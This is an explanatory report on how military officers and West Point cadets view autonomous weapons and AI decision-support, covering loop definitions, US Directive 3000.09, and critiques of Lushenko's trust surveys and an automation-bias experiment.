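# How military officers and enlisted personnel view autonomous weapons and AI risk

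## Autonomous weapons, trust and how soldiers are surveyed

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon when the targets are people. Governments have debated these weapons at the United Nations for well over a decade without agreeing on what the term covers. Meanwhile, armed forces have adopted other kinds of AI, including software that finds targets and recommends them to a commander.

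Researchers have only recently begun to ask the people who would use these systems what they think of them. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, finds the lack of research puzzling, since service members test the technology, field it and manage its use. Existing surveys, experiments and interviews cover whether military people expect the machines to work, whether they want their own side to have them, what they do when a machine gives them advice, and whether they worry about losing control of the machines. These separate questions are easy to confuse, partly because the terms are less precise than they seem.

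### The human and the loop

Most discussions of autonomous weapons describe a human as in, on or out of the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and attacking it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no one is involved after the weapon is activated.

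*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, describes weapons with a human in, on and out of the loop. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles, then dives on its target and explodes), had a human in the loop because operators largely piloted them and gave up control only in the final dive. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can run the whole mission but the operator can step in if something goes wrong. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars with the human out of the loop.

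The Altius also shows that the same drone can fit different labels, depending on how its users choose to run it. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether the drone engages or aborts, which puts the human back in the loop. A soldier could use a drone of this kind for a year without ever seeing it act autonomously.

The US Department of Defense uses other labels. Its governing document, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon much as above, but expressly includes weapons with a human on the loop, which an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank.

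Scholars differ in how they use terms for human control. Lushenko applies "human on the loop" to people who supervise an algorithm's recommendations, whom others would call humans "in the loop". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) adopts a definition of decision-support systems in which the system calculates and makes suggestions, and a person accepts or rejects them. The system does not fire weapons itself. The paper's American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with data from many sources to help staffs identify targets. Before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with twenty people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had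 needed more than two thousand. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

There is now a dispute over whether software like this should stay in a separate category from weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the chain of software leading to a strike is itself a weapon system. The argument has some merit, because a person who approves every recommendation without looking at it is only formally in the loop, and the weapon that follows may be as simple as a guided bomb.

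### What American policy requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Neither version bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop, though people often suppose otherwise. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out about the 2012 version before the rewrite. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

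On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update was still pending in July. Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make the human-judgment rule part of statute and require ways to stop a system and records of how it selected its targets. The rule has lacked a clear definition until now, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the setting.

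Allies use other phrases. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, counts three such phrases among Australia's coalition partners, and Britain's defence ministry uses "meaningful human control". Endorsing any of these phrases in a survey commits an officer to little, and an American and a British officer who both say yes may have different practices in mind.

### Trust, support and reliance

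Trust between people normally involves believing in the other person's competence and goodwill, with some risk of being let down. Some writers conclude that nobody can properly trust a machine, because it has no goodwill. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, use a definition of trust that doesn't require goodwill. A person needs only to have positive expectations of how the system will behave, in a situation where there is some risk, since trust means little where nothing can go wrong.

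Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will perform reliably. This definition suits an experiment, but it combines an expectation with an act, and a questionnaire captures only what people say about either. Separating trust, support and reliance is more useful. Trust is willingness to rely on a system because one expects it to perform as intended. Support is approval of its development or use. Reliance is what a person does with it.

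A hypothetical artillery officer, Major Hale, is given a loitering munition that can choose among vehicles in a marked area. She has watched it hit the right vehicle in thirty-eight of forty trial launches, and she trusts it to do about as well next time. She also believes that a person should decide on each killing, so when a pollster asks whether the army should own the weapon, she says no. Some months later, an armoured column is closing on her guns and jamming has cut the radio link, so she launches the munition in its autonomous mode. She now relies on a weapon that she trusts but does not support. Her deputy might support buying the weapon because the enemy has something similar, but doubt that it works in rain and be happy not to use it.

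Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Hale's trust would be badly calibrated if the trials had all taken place in a desert and the column were coming through a forest.

People can rely on a machine too much, following its advice when it is wrong (automation bias), or too little, rejecting its advice when it is right (algorithm aversion). Kahn and colleagues describe automation bias as a lapse of attention in which the user hands over part of the thinking and stops checking. The user may then act on bad advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Earlier research they cite found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, presumably because people who never catch a mistake stop looking for one.

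The standard military example of algorithm aversion is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own mistaken judgment. This simplifies what happened in a confused few minutes. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported a descending fighter. The crew did contradict correct data from Aegis, but that data was more a set of readings than a finished identification.

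Policy documents on military AI express much more concern about automation bias than about people disregarding the machine. Kahn and colleagues attribute this partly to AI systems now failing by producing plausible but false outputs, and partly to people blaming a harmful act more than a harmful failure to act. The psychological explanation fits the Vincennes poorly, because the crew's disregard of the machine there led to a missile launch.

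### Who answers the questions

Enlisted members serve without a commission, and the senior ones, such as sergeants and petty officers, run small teams day to day. Officers hold a commission to command. In an army, junior officers (lieutenants and captains) lead platoons and companies, field-grade officers (majors to colonels) command larger units and fill the planning staffs, and generals rank above them. Cadets are students training to become officers. Enlisted members are the large majority of most forces, and many of the people who would launch a drone or watch a sensor feed are enlisted.

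Researchers mostly survey officers and cadets because they attend military schools, where researchers can find several hundred of them at once. Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Kahn and colleagues surveyed cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. A British study that Lushenko cites drew on senior officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College.

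Even these groups have attracted little study. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, searched five databases for work on trustworthy autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2023 and kept 45 of 10,354 records. They label three of the 45 papers as surveys. One concerns the American public, one concerns anti-malware software, and the third tests whether promises repair trust in an autonomous system. Most of the other 42 argue a position or review other papers. Cools and Maathuis also use "automation bias" to mean trusting a machine too little as well as too much, so readers need to check the term's meaning wherever it appears.

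### Why the answers are hard to read

A convenience sample consists of people the researcher could reach, so its results may not hold for the whole force. The West Point study is better than most because it recruited from a course that every cadet must take. Kahn and colleagues call the result a representative cross-section, but that description applies to the 529 cadets who received the emailed invitation. The 236 who chose to complete the survey (44.6 percent) did so for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points, and they may differ from those who did not respond.

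Using cadets to stand in for officers is a larger leap. Kahn and colleagues defend it on the grounds that cadets receive military and AI-specific training and that many future senior leaders come from West Point. These are fair reasons to study cadets, but training does not give them the experience of having been responsible for a strike. Lushenko similarly suggests that his findings among senior officers probably extend from strategy down to tactics. This is plausible for officers who once commanded small units, but it remains a conjecture about the sergeants who serve in those units now.

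Rank and official policy also shape what people say. Lushenko expects social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others approve of, to be strong in armed forces because leaders set the norms by which subordinates adopt new technology. The setting of the surveys does little to reduce this bias. At West Point the course director sent the invitations, and the academy's theme that academic year was "The Human and the Machine". A cadet who says that AI is useful under careful human oversight may believe it or may be repeating what she has just learned, and a questionnaire cannot easily separate the two. The official message also changes, so a survey's date matters almost as much as its sample. In 2023 American officers worked under a newly revised directive on human judgment, whereas under the June 2026 memorandum the government is to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in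 warfighting.

Survey scenarios also differ from war. Just Security found no public report that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, although the Pentagon has not directly said that it has none, so most American respondents must be judging something they have never used. The West Point survey took a median of twelve minutes and posed a theoretical targeting task. Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which presents invented systems with randomly varied features. Such designs are good at showing which details change respondents' answers, but they cannot reproduce the noise, fatigue and fear in which the crew of the Vincennes misjudged an airliner.

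Differences in wording may distort comparisons between surveys the most, because they are the hardest to see in a table of results. One survey might ask officers about weapons that "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and another about weapons that an operator can halt at any moment. Both descriptions can fit the same weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but officers who read the first are more likely to picture a weapon that no one can stop. A third survey that says only "autonomous weapons" would leave each respondent to choose a definition. Cools and Maathuis describe such weapons as learning and adapting over time, which would exclude a radar-hunting drone of the 1990s that an air-defence officer might have in mind. A twenty-point difference in support between two surveys could therefore reflect disagreement about the weapons or a difference in what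 the officers were asked.

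## Senior American officers and what makes them trust military AI

In October 2023 Lushenko, an Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers attending that college and the Naval War College to learn which features of a military AI system make them trust it more or less. The war colleges prepare experienced officers for senior posts, and many future generals and admirals attend them. Most respondents were between 36 and 55 years old.

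The sample is small. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) counted nearly a hundred high-quality responses and called them a convenience sample that does not represent the US military as a whole, the Army or the Navy. In the full paper of January 2026, he says the officers represent those attending the two colleges, a far smaller population. Some were presumably students at the college where he taught, though he removed identifying details from the data.

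### Nine features, set at random

Every officer read the same opening. It described a large war between the United States and a "peer adversary", meaning an enemy of roughly equal strength, and said that the Army had begun to use a new military technology with AI in it. Below it came a profile of the technology with nine features, most of which Lushenko took from experiments on public attitudes to drones, AI and the use of force. Software set each feature at random:

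- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose (strikes, protection, intelligence collection or relaying communications)
- precision (moderate, substantial or maximum)
- control (manual, mixed between human and machine, or fully autonomous)
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of friendly soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission (low, medium or high)
- regulation (none, American or international)
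- another country that had adopted the technology (China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia)

The officer then rated the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Each officer rated nine profiles, which produced more than 800 ratings.

The "highest level" of civilian deaths in Lushenko's results could mean about two hundred people or many more. When discussing his results, he refers to bands of 0–2, 20–22 and 200–220 people. However, one officer commented on a system that kills one to two thousand civilians to save 0–2 soldiers. Since 0–2 matches one of the bands exactly, there may also have been a band for civilians above 200–220.

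A conjoint experiment suits a small group of busy people because each person supplies several observations. It also reduces the pressure to give an approved answer. An officer can give an autonomous system a lower rating without stating a view on autonomy, because eight other features change at the same time.

Random assignment also produces some strange machines, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. Lushenko concedes this, but argues that the strangeness resembles the uncertainty of military planning. That defence is not very convincing, because a planner who lacks information is not in the same position as one who has read something that makes no sense.

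The officers also worked fast. Lushenko treated completion times of one to ten minutes as a sign of attention, but even ten minutes allows only about a minute per profile. He checked consistency by showing the same profile before and after the other nine. The two answers agreed 87 percent of the time, which is reassuring for such a repetitive task.

### How to read the numbers

Lushenko converted the ratings from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale. An average of .50 is the midpoint between trust and distrust, and a difference of .25 is one point on the original scale.

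He reports two statistics. A marginal mean is the average rating of all profiles that share one level of a feature, such as full autonomy. An average marginal component effect is the average change in rating when a feature switches from a baseline level to another, across all combinations of the other features.

A made-up survey with only two features shows how they work. Suppose that an officer rates four systems:

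| Control | Civilian deaths | Rating | Converted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Few | 5 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | Many | 2 | .25 |
| Fully autonomous | Few | 4 | .75 |
| Fully autonomous | Many | 2 | .25 |

The marginal mean is .625 for mixed control (the average of 1.00 and .25) and .50 for full autonomy (the average of .75 and .25). With mixed control as the baseline, the effect of full autonomy is −.125.

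That average combines two different effects. Autonomy lowers the officer's rating of a system by a full point when few civilians die but has no effect when many die, because the officer has already given the deadlier systems low ratings. Researchers test for interactions to find out whether the effect of one feature depends on another in this way.

In the real survey, random assignment gave the autonomous and mixed-control profiles roughly the same mix of other features. Any gap between their average ratings should therefore come from the difference in control, apart from chance variation. Eight hundred ratings from a hundred officers carry less information than ratings from eight hundred officers would, because one officer's ratings tend to be similar. Lushenko's margins of error account for this.

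He describes the effects as changes in the probability of trust, which can mislead because the officers gave ratings. An effect of −.09 means that the average rating fell by about a third of a point on the five-point scale, not that nine officers in a hundred stopped trusting the system.

### What raised and lowered trust

These are the main results, with effects measured against the baseline named in the second column:

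| Feature | Comparison | Average trust at the first level | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest level against 0–2 | .47 | −.31 |
| Precision | Maximum against moderate | .70 | +.11 |
| Regulation | International against none | .67 | +.09 to +.10 |
| Control | Full autonomy against mixed | .59 | −.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection against strikes | .68 | +.07 |
| Purpose | Protection against strikes | .66 | +.05 |
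| Mission | High contribution against medium | .67 | +.04 to +.05 |
| Other adopters | Any country against Saudi Arabia | About .65 | None found |

Civilian deaths affected trust far more than any other factor. Their effect of −.31, about one and a quarter points on the original scale, was nearly three times that of precision and pushed average trust just below the midpoint. Trust fell when a system killed more than 20–22 civilians, no matter how much it contributed to the mission.

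Some officers weighed civilian lives against soldiers' lives. One would accept civilian casualties from a system "if it saves at least as many US soldiers". Lushenko sees the results as evidence against the argument by scholars Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz that remote and automated weapons erode moral restraint. The ratings show that officers care about civilian deaths when they read about them in a profile. But Renic and Schwarz are concerned with how such weapons affect the people who work with them, and a ten-minute survey of hypothetical systems can provide little evidence about that.

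Later evidence from Israel is consistent with Lushenko's findings. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made combat decisions with a replica of a real targeting system. The participants tended to reject the algorithm's advice, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. The Israeli researchers measured decisions, while Lushenko measured ratings, so the agreement between them adds some support to both.

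The American officers may not have been rating trust. Lushenko's definition of trust concerns a system's reliability, not whether its use is rightful, but the profile had already told the officers how the system performed. An officer who gives a 1 to a weapon that did exactly what its designers intended but killed two hundred civilians may have no doubts about its reliability and simply think that nobody should use it. If so, the largest effect in the study partly measures a lack of support.

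#### Autonomy and precision

Average trust was .59 for fully autonomous systems and .68 for systems under mixed control. The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those under mixed control, so more human control did not always bring more trust. Perhaps they saw little point in an AI system they had to operate by hand. "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," one officer wrote, but added that he or she had to weigh this against the large part AI would play in the future.

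The figure for full autonomy mostly reflects trust in systems that do not carry out strikes. Lushenko names four purposes and drew the levels of each feature equally often, so only about a quarter of the fully autonomous profiles described a system that carried out strikes. The rest collected intelligence, relayed communications or protected troops. The combination of full autonomy and strikes had an effect of −.12 on trust, while mixed control combined with one of the other three purposes had a positive effect of .10 or .11. The officers seem to object to autonomy most when a machine attacks without a person involved, as one would expect from the American policy debate.

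"Mixed control" is also a loose category. It could describe a weapon with a human in the loop or one with a human on the loop, and a weapon designer would need to know which the officers had in mind.

Precision had its largest effect at the top of the range. Average trust rose only from .59 to .62 between moderate and substantial precision, then to .70 at the maximum. This is awkward for developers because the officers gave little credit for improvements that fell short of the maximum. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

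#### Regulation

The officers in Lushenko's study trusted AI more when it was regulated, but who regulated it mattered much less. Lushenko stresses that trust was higher under international regulation, but it averaged .67 there and .66 under American regulation, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Lushenko had expected officers to prefer international rules, partly because broad oversight might spread the blame when something goes wrong. Officers who favoured congressional approval for the use of AI gave ratings .14 higher, and he suggests that such approval may also help shield commanders from blame. But he asked about Congress after the profiles and did not assign approval at random, so officers who already trust AI may simply be more comfortable with Congress approving it.

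The finding about Congress also passes only a lenient statistical test. Lushenko counts a result if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10 percent of the time, whereas most social scientists set the limit at 5 percent. With some twenty comparisons in the main analysis, a couple would pass the 10 percent test even if no feature had any effect. The result for protective systems also passes only the 10 percent test. The results for civilian deaths, precision, full autonomy and international regulation are much stronger.

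#### Other countries

Officers' average trust in AI was about the same whether the other country adopting it was China, Russia, France or any of the other three countries. Lushenko had expected officers to trust AI more when America's adversaries were also using it, and virtually all of them identified China and Russia as adversaries.

Opposing reactions may have cancelled each other out. Some officers felt less confident when an adversary had the technology, and one reasoned that China might have developed ways to counter it. Others may have felt that the United States had to keep up. The survey could also have missed a small effect, because each of the six countries appeared in only about 140 profiles.

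A larger problem is that every profile was set in a war against a peer adversary, so even an officer who read that France had adopted the technology was imagining a war with a powerful enemy. The experiment varied which other country had the technology but never compared a world with military competition to one without it. It also measured trust, and officers could want a weapon because China has it without expecting it to work any better. The result gives some reason to doubt that an adversary's adoption makes officers more confident in AI, but it provides little evidence about whether they feel pressure to adopt it themselves.

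The platform made no difference to officers' trust either. Lushenko had predicted more trust in ground systems, reasoning that the vividness of ground combat shapes what leaders believe. One officer called the domain "unimportant".

### Sceptical or trusting

Lushenko has described the officers' overall attitude differently in three accounts of the same survey. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point in January 2024, he wrote that service members "can be skeptical" of working alongside AI on the battlefield. In a policy brief printed in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), Lushenko wrote that "soldiers generally trust AI" but warned that their trust is not guaranteed. In the 2026 paper, he says his results suggest that service members remain sceptical.

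The numbers fit the second description slightly better. Most of the averages are between .58 and .70, between neutral and mildly trusting. An average of .65 corresponds to 3.6 on the five-point scale. A reported average fell below the midpoint only at the highest level of civilian deaths.

Even so, the overall average means very little, because it depends on which profiles Lushenko chose to include. Leaving out the highest level of civilian deaths would have raised it above .70 with no change in officers' views, and making every system a strike weapon would probably have lowered it. Comparing the average with a poll about autonomous weapons therefore can't show whether officers are more or less trusting than another group. The differences between features are the useful part of the experiment.

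### Support without trust

Lushenko ran a second experiment at the same two colleges in the same month and described it first, in an article dated 29 November 2023. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) published it as *AI and the future of warfare*. Lushenko (2023) sorted military uses of AI by the level of decision and by who oversees it, which gives four types of warfare:

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
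|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions | Centaur | Minotaur |
| Strategic decisions | Mosaic | Singleton, or "AI-general" |

In centaur warfare, people direct machines on the battlefield, for example to destroy an arms cache. In minotaur warfare, machines direct people, such as soldiers on patrol or warship crews. In mosaic warfare, people supervise strategy, but algorithms predict what the enemy will do and suggest plans. In singleton warfare, a machine has wide freedom to shape the course of the war.

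Each officer read a scenario about one of the four types, or a baseline scenario that specified neither the level of decision nor the oversight. Officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

The officers trusted AI less when it was used in strategy, even under human supervision. Trust was 10.5 percent lower than in the baseline group for mosaic warfare, where people supervise the AI, and 18.8 percent lower for singleton warfare, where a machine is in charge. Support for singleton warfare was also 18.3 percent below the baseline, but support for minotaur warfare was about 6.5 percent above it, the highest of the four types.

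The officers also supported minotaur warfare significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a trust paradox and considers it a serious problem, because officers may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare that go against their own preferences. He links their support to a belief among senior leaders that the United States will defeat a strong enemy by finding and striking targets faster.

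Lushenko put the explanation more bluntly in May 2024 in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke about how military culture shapes attitudes to AI. He said senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because military leaders describe AI as game-changing and necessary for keeping an edge over the enemy. This is plausible in an organisation where careers depend on carrying out the leadership's plans. But the experiment did not establish why officers thought as they did, so his account is only one possibility.

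A less troubling explanation is that a new weapon needs support before it can be tested enough to trust. An officer who gives a system a 4 for support and a 2 for trust may want the Army to develop and test it, but not use it until it works. That would be a sensible view of most military technology at an early stage. It would become dangerous if the same officer had to use the weapon in battle before the tests were finished. The survey did not distinguish between developing a system and sending it to war.

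The minotaur label is somewhat confusing because it has been used in different ways. The philosophers Rob Sparrow and Adam Henschke had used it earlier in 2023 for teams in which AI makes the decisions and people do what Henschke calls "the dirty work out in the field". On the podcast, Henschke said he expected AI to make such decisions mainly at the strategic level, whereas Lushenko's typology puts minotaur warfare at the tactical level. The officers therefore support something narrower than Sparrow and Henschke described, and their support does not extend to AI running the war.

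Trust was higher among officers who thought that the United States had a moral obligation to use military AI abroad, and among those who thought that other countries' adoption compelled it to follow. The finding about other countries is compatible with the conjoint experiment, where the identity of the other adopter made no difference, because an officer who believes in an AI arms race carries that belief into every scenario, whichever country is involved. More educated officers were less trusting, but almost all American officers have a university degree, so the comparison covers a narrow range.

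Lushenko then asks whether officers might support giving AI some control of nuclear weapons at the tactical level, even if they don't trust it. He admits this may seem outlandish and says the idea needs far more testing. The four types of warfare in his experiment concern AI in general, and support for a machine that directs a patrol is poor evidence of support for one that could launch a nuclear weapon.

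### The battlefield and the war room

The 2026 paper presents the conjoint experiment as a study of trust in AI for strategic decisions. It appeared in a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war. In *Computer says, "war"*, the issue's editors, Erskine and Miller (2026), describe their aim as moving attention "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room". They are interested in how leaders decide whether to start a war, which they distinguish from decisions about which targets to attack once it has begun.

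The scenario fits this purpose badly. In it, the war has already started, and the Army has a new technology that may fly, carry out strikes or relay communications. The officers do not advise a president or choose a strategy, and the opening does not mention a decision about whether to fight. When Lushenko first wrote about the data for the Modern War Institute, he described it as evidence about trust in AI "on the battlefield", which matches the scenario much more closely.

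Lushenko argues that the findings hold across the levels of war. The officers' work requires them to connect battles to campaigns and campaigns to national aims, so he reasons that they may consider the same factors at every level. He also cites a study by Marina Miron and colleagues, who found that senior British officers considered similar factors when they judged AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions.

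The argument is reasonable for the factors, since an officer who worries about civilian deaths from a drone strike will probably also worry about them when an algorithm recommends a campaign. But some of the features do not carry over easily. Precision has a fairly clear meaning for a weapon, which either hits the right target or doesn't, but it is hard to say what maximum precision would mean for advice about whether a rival is bluffing.

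Lushenko's other experiment gives a further reason for doubt, because the level of decision made a large difference. With a machine in charge, support rose slightly above the baseline for tactical decisions and fell by 18.3 percent for strategic ones. Officers might still weigh the same considerations in both settings, but they reach different conclusions. The 2026 paper itself cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room.

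The conjoint results are therefore best read as senior officers' views on AI used in battle. They do not show whether these officers would trust an algorithm's advice on starting a war. Lushenko suggests that anyone who doubts that the attitudes carry over repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or how to end a war.

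## West Point cadets and how they act on an algorithm's advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested what people do when a machine disagrees with a judgment they have already made. They asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft, gave them advice that was wrong about half the time, and recorded whether they changed their answers. The ratings that senior officers gave to imaginary systems in Lushenko's experiments do not show how people respond to such disagreement.

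The comparison group was 702 young members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. They came from the experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which included about 9,000 adults in nine countries, among them the United States, China, Russia and Britain. To match the cadets, Kahn and colleagues kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

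They had reasons to expect either result. Officers who must act quickly might hand decisions to a machine, especially if they knew their own limits better than the machine's. But West Point teaches every cadet about AI, and cadets who expect to use it in combat have a strong reason to learn when it fails.

### Friend or enemy

The task has a right answer because each aircraft belongs either to the participant's own country or to an adversary, and can be identified by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail.

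1. The participant practises on five clear images with no time limit, and learns after each one whether the answer was right.
2. A new image appears with one or more features partly or wholly hidden. The participant has 7 or 10 seconds to call the aircraft friendly or enemy.
3. A "team member" offers an identification. The screen describes this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still in testing and training.
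4. The screen reminds the participant of the first answer, and the participant keeps it or changes it.

Participants repeated steps 2 to 4 ten times, with five easier images followed by five harder ones. In the harder images, a feature could be missing, so participants could not always check the advice. In about one trial in nine, participants saw a message that the team could not be reached, and their first answer was final.

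Software randomly chose the adviser, its description and whether its advice was right. The advice was therefore no better than a coin toss, even when it came from an algorithm described as well tested. Participants were unlikely to discover this because they got feedback only during practice.

### Following bad advice

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier trials with an AI adviser, where participants could compare the advice with what they saw. The researchers classed switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, and failing to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion.

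| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 229 of 516 trials (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 trials (45.1%) |
| Automation bias in the regression, which covers only trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The regression gives higher rates because it leaves out the trials in which the AI was right, where cadets had no wrong advice to follow. The 516 trials seem to include both kinds, since 236 cadets doing five easier trials each, with an AI adviser in four-ninths of them, would produce about 524 trials in all. If half of the 516 contained wrong advice, the cadets made 20 errors in 258 trials, or 7.8 percent. The same calculation for the public gives 18 percent. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI, but these adjustments barely change the figures.

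The higher figures are more useful because they cover the cases where the algorithm was wrong. In those cases, about one in twelve of the cadets' answers went wrong with it, compared with nearly one in five of the public's. The cadets' rate is based on only twenty errors, and its margin of error runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent. The public's runs from 15.0 to 21.3 percent, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

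These figures may understate the difference between the groups. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could change a participant's answer only if the first one was right. If someone had already mistaken an enemy for a friend, wrong advice only confirmed the mistake. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft, so they had more right answers that wrong advice could change, yet they switched to the wrong answer less often.

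### Rejecting good advice

The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to believe. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. They would first have had to misidentify nearly every aircraft, although they had identified 77 percent correctly during practice.

More likely, most of these cadets had the right answer from the start and did not switch because they already agreed with the algorithm. The count treats them as having rejected it. Kahn and colleagues say their test of automation bias covers cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large to include only those cases. They concede that their measure of aversion can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer, but counting agreement as rejection is a different and bigger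 problem.

This undermines the paper's conclusions that both groups discounted good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce their aversion. Testing either conclusion would require data from the trials in which the AI was right and the participant's first answer was wrong. The Israeli experiment with a replica targeting system is better evidence that aversion is a real problem in armed forces.

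### Tested and untested algorithms

Across all ten trials, cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when testing was described as still under way (4.6 percent). The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Cadets switched about as often for an AI adviser (6.5 percent) as for a human analyst (6.1 percent).

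The exact rates are uncertain because the paper gives two sets of figures. The overall switching rates in the text are 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for the public, but a table of averages lists 14 and 23 percent, about twice as high. By either count, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

Kahn and colleagues regard the response to testing as a sign of calibrated trust. Giving more weight to an adviser with a better record was sensible, but the tested and untested advisers in this experiment were equally unreliable. The cadets were responding to a label, which in a real headquarters might be accurate or might just be the manufacturer's claim.

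The fact that the cadets rarely switched also doesn't necessarily show good judgment. The algorithm's advice was no better than a coin toss, so anyone reluctant to change an answer, for whatever reason, would have done well by ignoring it. If the algorithm had been right 95 percent of the time, the same reluctance would have made the cadets miss many correct identifications. Researchers could distinguish good judgment from stubbornness by varying the algorithm's actual accuracy and letting participants learn it.

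### Dangerous but not sinister

After the aircraft task, participants responded to seven statements about AI. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement, the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| It is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| It is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| It is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |
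| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |

Both groups were also interested in using AI in their daily lives, with net agreement just over 50.

These figures are the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed, although the paper at one point refers to 36.2 percent "of cadets". Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported that about twice as many cadets as members of the public worried about AI's dangers, but the net figures don't show that. If 60 percent of cadets agreed and 24 percent disagreed, while 50 percent of the public agreed and 34 percent disagreed, the net figures would be 36 and 16, but the share who were worried would be only a fifth higher among cadets. In the full 2022 sample, for which Horowitz and Kahn give ordinary percentages, 43 percent agreed that AI was dangerous.

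The cadets' answers are consistent, since a cadet could also find a rifle useful, exciting and dangerous without calling it sinister. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets worry about AI's reliability and the consequences of using it, rather than about malice in the technology. The cadets' doubts about accuracy support this, but the survey had no question about why they thought AI dangerous. Cadets who called it dangerous might have been thinking of a misidentified airliner, an enemy's drones, students using AI to cheat or a machine that nobody can stop.

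On the combined score for all seven statements, which runs from 0 to 1, cadets scored .61 and the public .59. Kahn and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but their test counts each person ten times, once for every aircraft. By a rough calculation, the difference would fall short of the usual standard for significance if each person were counted once. So the two groups had similar overall trust in AI but behaved quite differently when it gave them bad advice. In the regression, the score also did not predict who would follow that advice. These results are a good reason not to infer how much people will rely on AI from questionnaires about trust.

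### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets harder to mislead, but they say they can't prove it. Defense One's headline is bolder, but the experiment only compared people who had attended West Point with people who had not. It did not include any training, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

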